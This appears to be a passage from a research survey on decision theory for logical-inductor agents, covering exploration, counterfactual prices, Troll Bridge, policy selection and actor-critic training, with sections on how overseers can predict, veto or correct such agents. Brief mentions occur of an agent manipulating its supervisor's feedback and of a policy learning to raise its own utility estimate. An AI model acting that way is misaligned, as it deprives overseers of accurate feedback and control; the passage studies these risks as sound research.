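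*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for agents that learn the average reward of each action from experience. If such an agent keeps trying every action, it can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given the predictor's response to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes. An agent that stops exploring can settle on taking one box, because it may not have learned what taking both would earn.

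Their everyday example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so in the trial careful driving leads to fewer accidents and modestly longer journeys. Once people learn that such cars are always careful, drivers cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer than the trial suggested.

### Tests that others can see coming

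Abram Demski, who also works on logical-inductor agents, proposed a response in *Predictable Exploration* (2017). If random tests reveal only what happens when an action comes as a surprise, the agent should test on days that others can foresee. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, "the agent takes 5" would then trade at close to a dollar before a test of 5, and the test would earn almost \$105, so the agent could learn that it earns more when it is predictable.

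However, the agent's own traders can foresee the tests too. As with the published timetable, the pessimist can then be honest on test days and lie on all the others, so the conditional prices for actions the agent isn't about to take become unreliable again. Demski suggested basing the agent's choice on an earlier state of the market, which has run for less time. The traders in that earlier state can't foresee the tests, but other agents with more computing time can, and the agent has to act on cruder beliefs.

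Predictable tests also fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent who knows that the agent will cooperate can defect. Demski proposed testing policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. Two NicerBots playing each other move towards full cooperation. But Demski expected the standard logical-inductor agents to defect against NicerBot, and a shrewd opponent to hold out for a more generous version. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) tried to formalize predictable exploration, but its author later added a warning that it has major flaws.

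### When a test can't be undone

Taking the wrong bill in a random test loses only five dollars, but testing other actions could do permanent damage. An agent that tests a particular action with probability 1% at each decision has a 63% chance of trying it within a hundred decisions. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) lists some actions that nobody would want an agent to test at random, including launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward near the ground. Making the tests rarer only postpones the damage, since density-zero exploration still tries every action infinitely often. Demski wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that such an agent would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, if there were one.

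The model behind the favourable result for exploration leaves out this danger. Each day has its own utility, so a car wrecked on Monday doesn't lower Tuesday's score. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* defended the method by arguing that an agent learns mostly from tests made by similar but simpler agents, few of which would be seriously harmed. The reply was that this wouldn't make the agent itself explore any less.

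A theorem about learning agents in general suggests that the conflict is hard to avoid. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered agents that are guaranteed, in any environment a computer could simulate, to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are then in. They showed that if no course of action in the true environment leads to near-perfect reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They count the second outcome as incapacitation.

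The proof uses the fact that, for any plan the agent has given up, there is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try would bring perfect reward forever. An agent that never tries again would fail in that world, so it has to keep trying every plan. If each attempt at a self-destructive plan has at least a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had earlier observed that such an agent must explore every trap in case it hides a high reward. Once caught in a trap, the agent counts as optimal because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

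### Exploring only when the information is worth it

The main alternative to forced tests is what Demski calls VOI-exploration, for "value of information". The agent tries an unpromising action only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by trying it.

Cohen and colleagues give a worked example. A safe action always pays ½. A doubtful action pays 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of ½ to that day never coming and ¼ to the action paying from the start, and it values each day's reward at 0.9 times the previous day's. On a scale where a reward of 1 every day is worth 1, always playing safe is worth 0.5. Trying the doubtful action once, on the first day, is worth

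$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the action on day 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never pay has risen to 102/103, and another test is worth at most about 0.455. The agent stops exploring, perhaps for good, even though the action might start paying the next day.

An agent like this never presses a button that it believes would destroy the world. But if it wrongly believes that an action is disastrous, it never finds out, as with the rich trader's trick. Guarantees of learning therefore have to assume that the environment has no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from. Demski outlined two such guarantees as goals for future proofs. The weaker one assumes that there are no traps and that the market is nearly certain of this from the start. The stronger one makes no assumption about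 initial beliefs, and aims to show that only a belief in traps can keep the agent from exploring enough. Both proofs would also need the agent to get good feedback and, probably, to face no problems like Newcomb's.

*Musings on Exploration* argued that unfounded fears would rarely last, because most real traps leave evidence elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests in empty places show what a full arsenal would do. A commenter objected that such evidence sometimes doesn't exist, as when the only experiment that could settle a physics question might itself cause the feared catastrophe.

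Misplaced confidence is dangerous too. Aryal and colleagues simulated a choice between two slot machines. In 99% of worlds, the machine that paid out more often could also lose the agent 1,000 points. An ordinary Bayesian agent that began 99% sure the world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 0.65. The rate was 0.04 for an agent that judged each machine by its worst case, and the same for a Bayesian agent with accurate initial beliefs. When 99% of worlds were safe, the worst-case agent typically won about 40 points fewer than it could have, compared with 0.4 fewer for the accurate Bayesian agent. These Bayesian agents did not calculate the value of information, but an agent that did would also have to use its initial beliefs to judge the danger.

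An agent can also learn from a mentor who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a stricter standard for a learner with a mentor, based on the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. By that measure, an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of a thousand steps has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

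If an agent keeps its beliefs in a market, a mentor's choices would settle bets without forced tests. The market would still refund bets on actions the mentor never takes, and those actions are likely to include the dangerous ones whose prices an overseer most wants to trust.

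## Contracts that price counterfactuals directly

False prices for untaken actions persist because the market refunds every bet on them. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considered a contract without a refund. The market's language includes a new kind of sentence, $C(A \mid B)$, which means "if the agent did B, A would follow". The market prices these sentences directly instead of calculating their prices from others. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to these counterfactual prices.

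One rule connects the new sentences to observable facts:

$$C(A \mid B) \land B \rightarrow A.$$

If the agent does B and A doesn't follow, the sentence is false. For example, a contract on "if the agent took the coastal road, it would arrive on time" becomes worthless once the agent takes that road and arrives late. If the agent goes inland instead, the rule doesn't apply and the contract stays open. Its owner gets neither a refund nor a payment, but can still sell the contract for whatever other traders will pay.

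Demski compares this to probability theory, which requires the probabilities of A and not-A to add up to 1 but doesn't fix either number. Counterfactual beliefs could be just as subjective, with a few rules to keep them coherent. The agent is also never forced to run tests, and explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up by exploring.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

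Evidential decision theory rates an action by what you would expect on learning that you had taken it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it would bring about. They disagree when an action is a symptom of something it doesn't cause. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Learning that you smoke is evidence that you will get cancer, so smoking is a mistake under the evidential theory. The causal theory permits it because smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

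An agent that acts on conditional prices is evidential, because the action serves as evidence about the outcome in a conditional price. An agent that acts on the new contracts is causal in Demski's broad sense, which covers any agent that evaluates actions with separate counterfactuals, whether or not these follow physical causes.

### Troll Bridge

The case for separate counterfactuals rests largely on a problem described in *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent chooses whether to cross a bridge. It gets 10 points for crossing safely, 0 for staying off, and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it.

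The agent prices a sentence at one dollar if it is provable and at zero if it is refutable. The agent plays chicken, meaning that it crosses if "the agent crosses" has a price of exactly zero, and doesn't cross if "the agent doesn't cross" has a price of exactly zero. Otherwise, it crosses only if its expected payoff conditional on crossing is strictly higher than its expected payoff conditional on not crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-price clause, so an agent that crosses because it expects to gain by crossing is safe.

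Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. Since prices respect proofs, the expected payoff conditional on crossing is −10 wherever it is defined. That is worse than 0, so the agent can't have crossed because the comparison favoured it.
3. The zero-price clause must have made it cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
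4. So if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable.

Once the agent finds this proof, its conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10 and it stays off the bridge. It would still refuse to cross, giving up 10 points, if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point. The agent is certain that crossing would set off the explosion, whereas a sensible agent would weigh the small chance that its own logic is faulty against the gain.

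Past safe crossings don't protect the agent either. Suppose it runs random tests, and the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as a test. According to *Troll Bridge*, which omits the proof of this case, a logical-inductor agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, until it finds the argument and stops crossing.

A commenter thought the agent's reasoning could be sane, because an agent had better not cross if crossing would show that its logic is broken. The reply compared the decision to judging a chess move, where a player has to work out what follows from the move without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

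### Where counterfactual prices stop the argument

Counterfactual prices block step 2. Suppose they give crossing an expected payoff of 10. A proof of S forces the conditional expectation down to −10, but no rule forces the counterfactual expectation to match it. The agent may then have crossed because it expected to gain 10 points, in which case the troll leaves the bridge alone. Step 3 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem can't be applied and this route to a proof of S fails.

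Without that proof, nothing lowers the conditional expectation either, so both kinds of price for crossing can be 10. They would differ only if S were provable. An agent could also avoid the problem by letting its ordinary prices follow proofs more loosely, but *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this unprincipled, because more accurate beliefs would then lead to worse decisions.

A commenter there objected that a troll could target the new system. If the agent's counterfactual reasoning follows a logic of its own, the troll could blow up the bridge whenever that logic is inconsistent, and the original argument could then be repeated within that logic. Demski answered that counterfactuals should obey too few rules for this to work. The design still only permits crossing and doesn't guarantee it, because traders could come to believe such a logic, and with a bad initial division of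 wealth the agent might again refuse to cross.

### Why the two kinds of price should agree

If prices don't have to reflect proofs, absurd prices might also be allowed. Demski restricts prices with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds \$1, the opaque box holds \$10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. An undecided agent gives itself a 50% chance of taking only the opaque box. It regards the contents as already fixed, so its counterfactual expectation for taking only that box is \$5. Its conditional expectation is \$10, because the predictor is never wrong.

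Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a ticket for \$2. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays the agent's winnings minus \$5, and otherwise it pays nothing. The agent values the ticket using conditional expectations, as it would for a bet on any other event. It sees a 50% chance of receiving \$5, so it values the ticket at \$2.50 and buys it.

While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for \$1. Selling is now part of the choice, so the agent uses counterfactual expectations. If it took one box, it would expect to win \$5, so the ticket would be worth nothing on average. If it took both, the ticket would be void. The agent therefore sells in either case and loses \$1 over the two deals, even though it learned nothing between them and the bookmaker knew no more than it did.

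Eisenstat, who had favoured freer counterfactuals, came to accept the argument. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a related result against causal decision theory. It presents a single choice in which following the theory loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book spread over time.

Philosophers disagree about how much such losses prove. Schwarz points out that bets can interfere with one another, and an agent who cares about the net result of all its deals needn't accept each one separately. He also asks why the mere possibility of a sure loss should matter. In *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a series of choices in which agents who follow evidential decision theory predictably earn less than those who follow causal decision theory. He argues that for almost any two theories, some cases favour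 each.

A more specific objection appeared under *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of Demski's argument. It concerns the agent that goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it. A bet that rewards going right could make going right sensible, so it would no longer be a sign of damage and the gap between the two expectations would vanish. Demski answered with a bet too small to affect the choice. With a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, the agent pays a millionth of a point for a ticket worth 2 points if a ray hits and it goes right. While choosing to go left, it sells the ticket for a tenth of a millionth, which guarantees a tiny loss.

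The argument is weakest for the actions an overseer most needs to check. The bookmaker's profit shrinks in proportion to the probability of the action. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of taking one box and the two expectations differed by \$10, the ticket would be worth a thousandth of a cent. At probability zero there is no ticket to sell, and the two expectations can differ by any amount.

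### How a false price can last for ever

Trading may not make the two kinds of price agree, even if they should. Demski tested this on a repeated version of the same Newcomb game, with two rival hypotheses about what the agent would win. $P$ is the price of "the agent takes one box".

| Hypothesis | Winnings from one box | Winnings from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: the choice can't affect the contents | $10P$ | $1 + 10P$ |
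| Logical: the prediction always matches the choice | 10 | 1 |

Suppose traders who hold the physical hypothesis have most of the money. If the agent is almost certain to take both boxes, $P$ is close to 0 and both hypotheses predict \$1 for that choice. They disagree only about the payoff from taking one box, which the agent doesn't do, so the result gives no evidence about which hypothesis is right.

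A test should be possible when the agent's choice is uncertain. At $P = 0.5$, the physical hypothesis gives prices of \$5 for one box and \$6 for both, while the logical hypothesis still predicts \$10 and \$1. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a contract on the winnings from one box at \$5 and sells one on the winnings from both at \$6.

If the agent takes one box, it wins \$10, and the one-box contract rises to \$10. Nobody observes what taking both would have earned. The physical traders now know that the opaque box was full, so they value the other contract at \$11, and their money sets its price. The trader gains \$5 on one contract and loses \$5 on the other:

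| The agent takes | One-box contract | Both-boxes contract | Trader's net | Net if the market refunded untaken actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | \$5 → \$10 | \$6 → \$11 | \$0 | +\$5 |
| Both boxes | \$5 → \$0 | \$6 → \$1 | \$0 | +\$5 |

The trader correctly predicts every payoff the agent receives but makes no money. Trading only one of the contracts doesn't help, since it wins or loses \$5 with equal probability. The same holds for any other $P$, because the one-box contract goes to \$10 with probability $P$ and to \$0 otherwise, which averages to today's price. The trader can profit only by predicting the agent's choice better than the market does.

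This is worse in one respect than the 5 and 10 problem, where a few tests ruined the rich pessimist. Here the false price can remain even after the agent has taken each action thousands of times, because every round leaves one contract that no observation can settle.

It is debatable whether the price is false. Eisenstat once defended it as reasonable for an agent who suspects that the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment. Demski worries that a market that protects this belief would also prevent an agent from learning simpler lessons by experiment.

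The false price also might not last. A commenter argued that the physical traders would be left with contracts that only their opponents would buy, at much lower prices. Demski replied that an attempt to show that the false price collapses had failed, and that a proof would be welcome. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* lists the question as open.

### Further rules, or a different refund

One remedy would add rules that make counterfactual prices match conditional prices over time, at least where the agent gets good feedback. The rules mustn't force the two to be equal every day, because if a proof of "if B, then A" always pushed $C(A \mid B)$ to one dollar, the troll argument would work again. Demski described what such rules should achieve but didn't find any.

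Demski conjectured that a patient agent that doesn't fear traps would keep trying an action whose two prices stay far apart, because finding out which price is right could be valuable. This might help, but the Newcomb example shows that trying an action may not be enough.

Another remedy restores the refund but stops the price from responding to proofs. An ordinary conditional bet consists of two contracts that trade separately. Once there is a proof that the payoff is −10 if the agent crosses, the contract "the agent crosses, and the payoff is 10" becomes worthless, which lowers the conditional price. Demski sketched a bundle whose parts traders can't separate. A trader who used the proof to bet against crossing would collect only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. If the agent crosses safely every time, that trader loses money, and the price of crossing can stay high.

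In the Newcomb game, the refund would let the trader with correct predictions earn \$5 a round. But it would also let the pessimist's trick work again for actions the agent never takes, and Demski expected the agent to need the zero-price clause again. Demski called the bundle "a huge hack" and didn't work out how a logical inductor would price it.

### Human correction of counterfactual prices

An agent working alone can't observe the results of actions it didn't take, but a person can sometimes judge them. Suppose the market puts "if the agent asked for permission, it would lose the whole day" at 95 cents, and the agent therefore never asks. A supervisor who answers such requests in a minute could correct the price without waiting for the agent to ask. The supervisor could also warn the agent in this way about traps the supervisor knows about.

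Demski expected such corrections to be sparse, because nobody wants to review every alternative to every decision. People could focus on prices that look badly wrong. However, they are poor at expressing judgements as numerical rewards, and worse at estimating the total value of an action, which requires predicting its long-term effects. Approving or disapproving of an action is easier, but then the agent makes less use of its own knowledge and planning. People could also set limits, such as a low ceiling on the value of a choice that would clearly destroy something important.

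Demski also suggested modelling the person as a logical inductor, whose early judgements may be terrible but improve with thought. The proposal assumes that the feedback is uncorrupted, so it does not protect against an agent that manipulates its supervisor. Demski did not specify how a correction would enter the market or how much money it would move between traders.

All three remedies remained sketches in 2021, when Demski wrote of having "not yet concretely constructed any way out". A January 2026 comment on the blog post *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, drawing on a literature review by the AI model Claude, still gave that sentence as Demski's position. Human feedback had mattered to Demski partly because Eisenstat's theorem about when an agent has no wish to modify itself required feedback on counterfactuals. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) took a different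 approach to self-modification, sketching proofs for agents that choose by conditional expectations calculated from their initial beliefs. It assumed that the environment rewards or punishes self-modification only through its effect on behaviour.

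## An agent whose early prices choose how later prices are used

Every agent described so far acts on its latest prices, which reflect more proofs and more experience than earlier ones. But in some problems an agent earns less because it knows more. Garrabrant listed this as a second obstacle for logical-inductor agents, alongside the lack of evidence about untaken actions.

The original problem is called counterfactual mugging. As Demski and colleagues describe it, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth \$45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses \$10, so an agent that acts on what it now knows refuses.

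Garrabrant's version replaces the coin with a random bit $b_n$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's market has learned the bit by day $n$. The predictor has its own, much more powerful market $Q_n$, which learns the bit much later but can work out what the agent would do given either value. The utility is

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100 \cdot b_n \cdot Q_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0)}{1000}.$$

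In dollars, before the division by 1,000, the agent always receives the bill it takes. If the bit is 1, it also receives a bonus of up to \$100, which depends on how likely the predictor thinks it is that the agent would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. There are four ways to respond to the bit:

| Response to the bit | Received if 0 | Received if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | \$10 | \$10 | \$10 |
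| Always take 5 | \$5 | \$105 | \$55 |
| Take 5 on 0, take 10 on 1 | \$5 | \$110 | \$57.50 |
| Take 10 on 0, take 5 on 1 | \$10 | \$5 | \$7.50 |

An agent that knows the bit ends up in the first row, because taking 10 is better in both cases. If the bit is 0, there is no bonus. If the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which today's action can't change. Random tests don't help, even though this predictor can foresee them, because the agent learns from them only what each bill is worth given the bit it has already seen.

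Garrabrant thinks the problem is common, though this version of it is odd. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, accepting a small social penalty, so that refusing won't give them away when they do have a secret. Poker players bluff for similar reasons. Before seeing the bit, an agent would also want to commit to taking 5 when the bit is 0, so it has a reason to rewrite its own decision rule.

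### A market that chooses a policy before it learns the bit

Updateless decision theory avoids the loss by choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, using the beliefs the agent had before it observed anything. An ordinary Bayesian agent can return to those beliefs at any time. A logical inductor has no such beliefs to return to, because its first prices are close to arbitrary. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* tried to provide them by using an inductor that starts without any theorems and learns a theory by conditioning on its theorems. The resulting agent was uncertain about which theory was true, rather than about the results of calculations, as it needed to be.

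Demski suggested a cruder substitute in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), developing an idea from *Predictable Exploration*. The agent uses one market at two times. A function $f$ picks an early day $m = f(n)$, far before day $n$. The prices on day $m$ choose a policy $p$ from a list $\Pi_n$, and the policy is a program that takes the prices on day $n$ as input and outputs an action:

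$$p_n = \arg\max_{p \in \Pi_n} \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x) \mid f(x) = m,\ \text{policy}(x) = p\big), \qquad A_n = p_n(P_n).$$

On occasional test days, which the early market can't foresee, the agent uses a random policy from the list instead.

The formula refers to an unspecified day $x$ because the early market may not yet trade sentences about day $n$ itself. Suppose $f(n)$ is the base-2 logarithm of $n$, rounded down. Then day 10 is the early day for every day from 1,024 to 2,047, so the day-10 prices give each policy's expected utility on an unspecified day in that range.

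For Garrabrant's problem, a run on day 1,024 goes as follows:

1. The agent looks up the prices from day 10. By then the market had learned only the first ten bits, so it gave even odds on every bit from number 1,024 to number 2,047.
2. It compares the four policies in the table. If the early prices are accurate, they give average payoffs of \$10, \$55, \$57.50 and \$7.50, and the agent selects "take 5 on 0, take 10 on 1".
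3. It runs the market to day 1,024, by which time the bit is known. Suppose it is 0. The market now expects \$5 from taking 5 and \$10 from taking 10.
4. The policy reads the price of "the bit is 1", finds it close to zero, and outputs 5. The agent takes the five-dollar bill.

On a day when the bit is 1, the same policy outputs 10. The predictor can repeat the selection and feed the policy a 0, so it predicts that the policy would output 5 if the bit were 0, and the agent receives \$110.

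The method works only if the early market cannot calculate the bit. Demski analysed a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is the result of a hard calculation. The agent learns to pay as long as the calculation is too hard for the market on day $f(n)$. If that market can already do the calculation, the agent refuses, as it would if it used its latest prices.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

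Extra computing time can hurt an agent even when nothing is random. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, the agent faces Newcomb's two boxes but has far more computing time than the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs a market for 32 days and fills the opaque box if "the agent takes one box" trades at 95 cents or more. An agent that runs its market for 1,024 days can calculate exactly what the predictor did, so it treats the contents as a known fact and takes both boxes. The predictor can't reproduce that calculation, but it learns from similar cases that such agents take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

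Policy selection solves this if the agent chooses its policy before the predictor makes its forecast. With the early market at day 10 and the predictor at day 32, the predictor has time to repeat the selection and respond to the policy. The early prices can then reflect that a policy of taking one box leads to a full box. The agent can even use them to find a slightly better policy of taking one box with a probability just above 95%. With boxes of \$1,000 and \$1,000,000, that earns about \$1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead put in an amount proportional to its confidence, the best policy would be to take one box every time.

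Agents that search for proofs have no similar remedy. In a comment on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considered a predictor that uses a stronger proof system than the agent's. The agent would have to commit early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have established that the predictor's proofs are sound. Limits related to Löb's theorem make it very unlikely that any moment satisfies both conditions. A market can come to trust the stronger system based on the system's record, without proving that it is sound.

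The method also resists a kind of blackmail. A predictor sends the agent a letter demanding \$1,000 if either a rare disaster is about to happen or the agent will pay, but not both. An agent that reads the letter and then goes by conditional prices will pay, because the letter and the payment together imply that there is no disaster. The early market compares policies instead. If the disaster has a 1% chance and costs \$1,000,000, a policy of never paying loses \$10,000 on average. A policy of paying has the same chance of disaster and also loses \$1,000 in the other 99% of cases.

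### How early is early enough

Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because all these results depend on a good choice of $f$. The early market must have run long enough for its prices to be sensible, but not so long that they reflect facts the agent would do better to ignore. With the logarithm, the agent has to wait until day 1,073,741,824 to use the prices from day 30. A slower-growing function covers more problems, since more facts are still unknown on the early day, but the agent then takes even longer to reach reasonable policies.

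A commenter suggested looking for such problems at the beginning and deciding immediately how to respond. The reply was that a market's initial beliefs would be too poor for the market to recognise these problems. Another suggestion was to let an even earlier market decide how the early one is used. *Predictable Exploration* had considered such a hierarchy and found that it does not settle which stage is the earliest that should have any power. *Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, describes the same gap in updateless decision theory generally. Designers have to supply the agent's starting beliefs, and nobody has settled which mathematical truths those should include.

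For some problems, even the prices of a very early market may reflect too much information. Suppose a creator ran the agent's code only after predicting that the agent would plant flowers. The agent finds planting flowers a chore but prefers it to never existing. It has reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. If the deductive process starts with facts about the agent or data from its sensors, there may be no time before the agent knows this.

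In principle, a policy could respond to every price on day $n$, but the early market can't evaluate all such policies, so Demski's agent starts with a short list and adds to it slowly. If the list grew too fast, the agent would tend to choose policies that the market had overrated. Suppose a thousand policies are each worth \$50 and the estimates are wrong by up to \$10 in either direction. The highest estimate will then be close to \$60. A trader could correct this error, and profit, by betting against all the top-rated policies, but only if the list grew slowly enough for the trader to find them. Demski thought that a suitable growth rate probably exists but did not work it out.

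Demski and colleagues also point out that a sentence stating the market's complete price list is longer than any sentence the market prices at that time, so the market has no useful probabilities for its own future states. Eisenstat's unpublished repair adds prices for these long sentences. These new prices must make today's price of any ordinary sentence equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a sentence at 60 cents today might go to 80 or 40 cents with equal probability. The rule also allows the market to assign probability one to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's, and further rules would have to exclude this because any real change would then have probability zero.

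Policy selection solves the 5 and 10 problem, because the tests eventually show what each policy earns. Demski was fairly sure that it fails on Troll Bridge. The prices of a very early market won't reflect the argument against crossing, but as long as $f$ keeps growing, the early market's prices will eventually reflect it.

### Commitment against learning

Demski later worked with Martín Soto on a more principled version. Demski and colleagues didn't think the result was very good, but Soto concluded from the work that, in general, an agent of this kind can't have the full benefits of both commitment and learning. Any change in market prices is an update on some information, but an agent that hears a fact and acts as if it hadn't has not updated in the relevant sense, because the information doesn't affect its decisions. The market's guarantees are about prices that keep improving, so the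 agent gives up those guarantees wherever its actions don't respond to an improvement.

Suppose the day-10 prices favour a policy that ignores the tide when choosing a road. On day 20, traders discover that the coastal road floods, and the market's prices are accurate from then on. With the logarithm, the agent won't use the day-20 prices to choose a policy until day 1,048,576. Until then it keeps driving into the water, except when it occasionally tests other policies.

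It doesn't help to learn everything first and then decide what to use. The agent loses its commitment if that decision depends on everything it has learned, and otherwise it isn't using the information. One reader replied that an agent can avoid this by choosing its policy without using a fact and then applying the policy to that fact. In the worked run, for example, the policy does respond to the bit. But facts that bear on which policy is best, such as the flooding, still have no effect until the early market learns them.

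Another reader proposed that the agent always update on what it calculates and never on what it observes. Thinking clearly would then never be a disadvantage. The agent would lose money when the coin is a digit of π, but the reader doubted that such cases are common. Soto answered that bargaining between agents often has the same structure. Two drivers heading straight for each other would each like to be visibly committed to not swerving before the other has decided. Each can gain an advantage by deciding earlier, with less thought, but if both do so, they crash. *Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades* (2026) notes, however, that agents that had never considered one another can start to cooperate only by responding to new calculations, which probably breaks some of the properties that commitment is meant to secure.

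Demski and colleagues partly work out what an agent should ignore. In their variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay the \$10 only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues hope to find rules that would make a market agent reason this way about calculations too, but haven't found them. Soto thought that a slowly learning early market is about the best one can do, and that any problem it leaves unsolved has no solution.

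### Two price lists and a policy

An overseer who reads only the day-1,024 prices in the worked run sees an expected \$5 for one bill and \$10 for the other, and then watches the agent take the worse one. Prices still determine the action, but some of them are more than a thousand days old. To predict the action, the overseer needs the day-10 prices, today's prices, the list of policies and the rule for tests. The day-10 prices also explain the choice. The agent takes the \$5 bill because of a \$110 payoff in a case that today's market shows did not happen.

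The day-1,024 market can also repeat the selection, so "the agent takes 5" should trade close to a dollar. An overseer who only wants to forecast the action can therefore use today's list. Today's prices for the alternatives are less reliable, because traders can foresee the tests by day 1,024, and tests they can foresee don't bankrupt a pessimistic trader.

The delay matters most when something is going wrong. Even if today's market prices "the car will be damaged" at 95 cents, the agent will still drive if the policy it chose on day 10 doesn't use that contract. The overseer can see the danger and veto the trip. But correcting today's prices for the other road would change nothing if the policy doesn't use them either. The overseer would have to change the policy or the old prices the agent used to choose it.

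## A policy that does its own calculations beside the market

In the designs so far, the part that chooses actions is short enough to read. It picks the highest price, or it runs a policy from a small list. A self-driving car makes many small choices every minute, and nobody could write a formula that turns a list of prices into steering movements. Designers would more likely train a policy, such as a neural network, with the prices as one of several inputs. Training can produce any calculation that helps, including forecasts that never appear in the market.

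Demski also had a theoretical reason for wanting the part that chooses actions to learn. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) points out that logical-inductor agents attach a fixed decision rule to a market that learns. Almost the only point in favor of their choices is that they are best according to the market's prices, which is true by construction.

### Training an actor with a critic

Learning to predict is easy in one respect, because the result shows which way to adjust. If "it will rain today" traded at 30 cents and it rained, any higher price would have been better. A driver learns much less from arriving late. The mistake may have happened twenty minutes before it had any effect, so the driver can't easily tell which choice caused the delay. Even if the driver knew, arriving late by one road doesn't show whether the other would have been faster.

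Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. Actor-critic learning, the usual way to bridge it, trains two components. The critic predicts total future reward and, like any predictor, learns from results. The actor is the policy, and it learns from changes in the critic's prediction.

In a market agent, the market can be the critic. Suppose the expected utility of a trip is 0.60 before a junction, where the policy is equally likely to go either way. The policy turns inland, and the expected utility rises to 0.70. Training uses this rise of 0.10 to make the policy more likely to turn inland in similar situations. Under a common version of the training rule, with a step size of 1, the probability of turning inland next time rises from 50% to about 51%.

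This training uses the prices to shape the policy, but the policy can learn things that the prices don't contain. Suppose gulls sit on the sea wall on mornings when the coastal road is flooded. Whenever the policy takes that road with gulls in view, the expected utility drops as soon as the car reaches the water, and training makes the policy slightly less likely to do so again. Eventually the policy turns inland when it sees gulls, even if no trader has noticed them.

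A policy can also learn without a critic. Policy-gradient methods give every earlier action some credit for each later reward. Demski compares this to paying a chief executive a fixed share of a quarter's earnings without knowing whether the earnings were good. Bad actions get credit too, but the errors average out if the agent meets the same situations often enough. Demski had conjectured that learning to act always requires a separate predictor, but conceded in the comments that such a method was a plausible counterexample. A policy trained this way might learn to act without using the market at all.

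With a critic, the agent has two layers, one optimized for accuracy and the other for reward. The designers have to protect the first from the second, because if the policy could directly raise the estimate of expected utility, training would reward it for doing that instead of for driving well. Demski found the split unsatisfying, partly because the predictor needs some guidance from the agent's goals about which questions to spend time on.

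### A trader that copies the policy

There is a strong argument that the market's prices will come to reflect the policy's private forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues give its general form before their theorems. If an efficient program can find a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can run that program and profit from the pattern. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the prices must come to reflect the pattern. The policy is a program too, so a trader could run the same calculation and bet on the result. Nobody needs to write this trader, because the construction eventually includes every efficient one.

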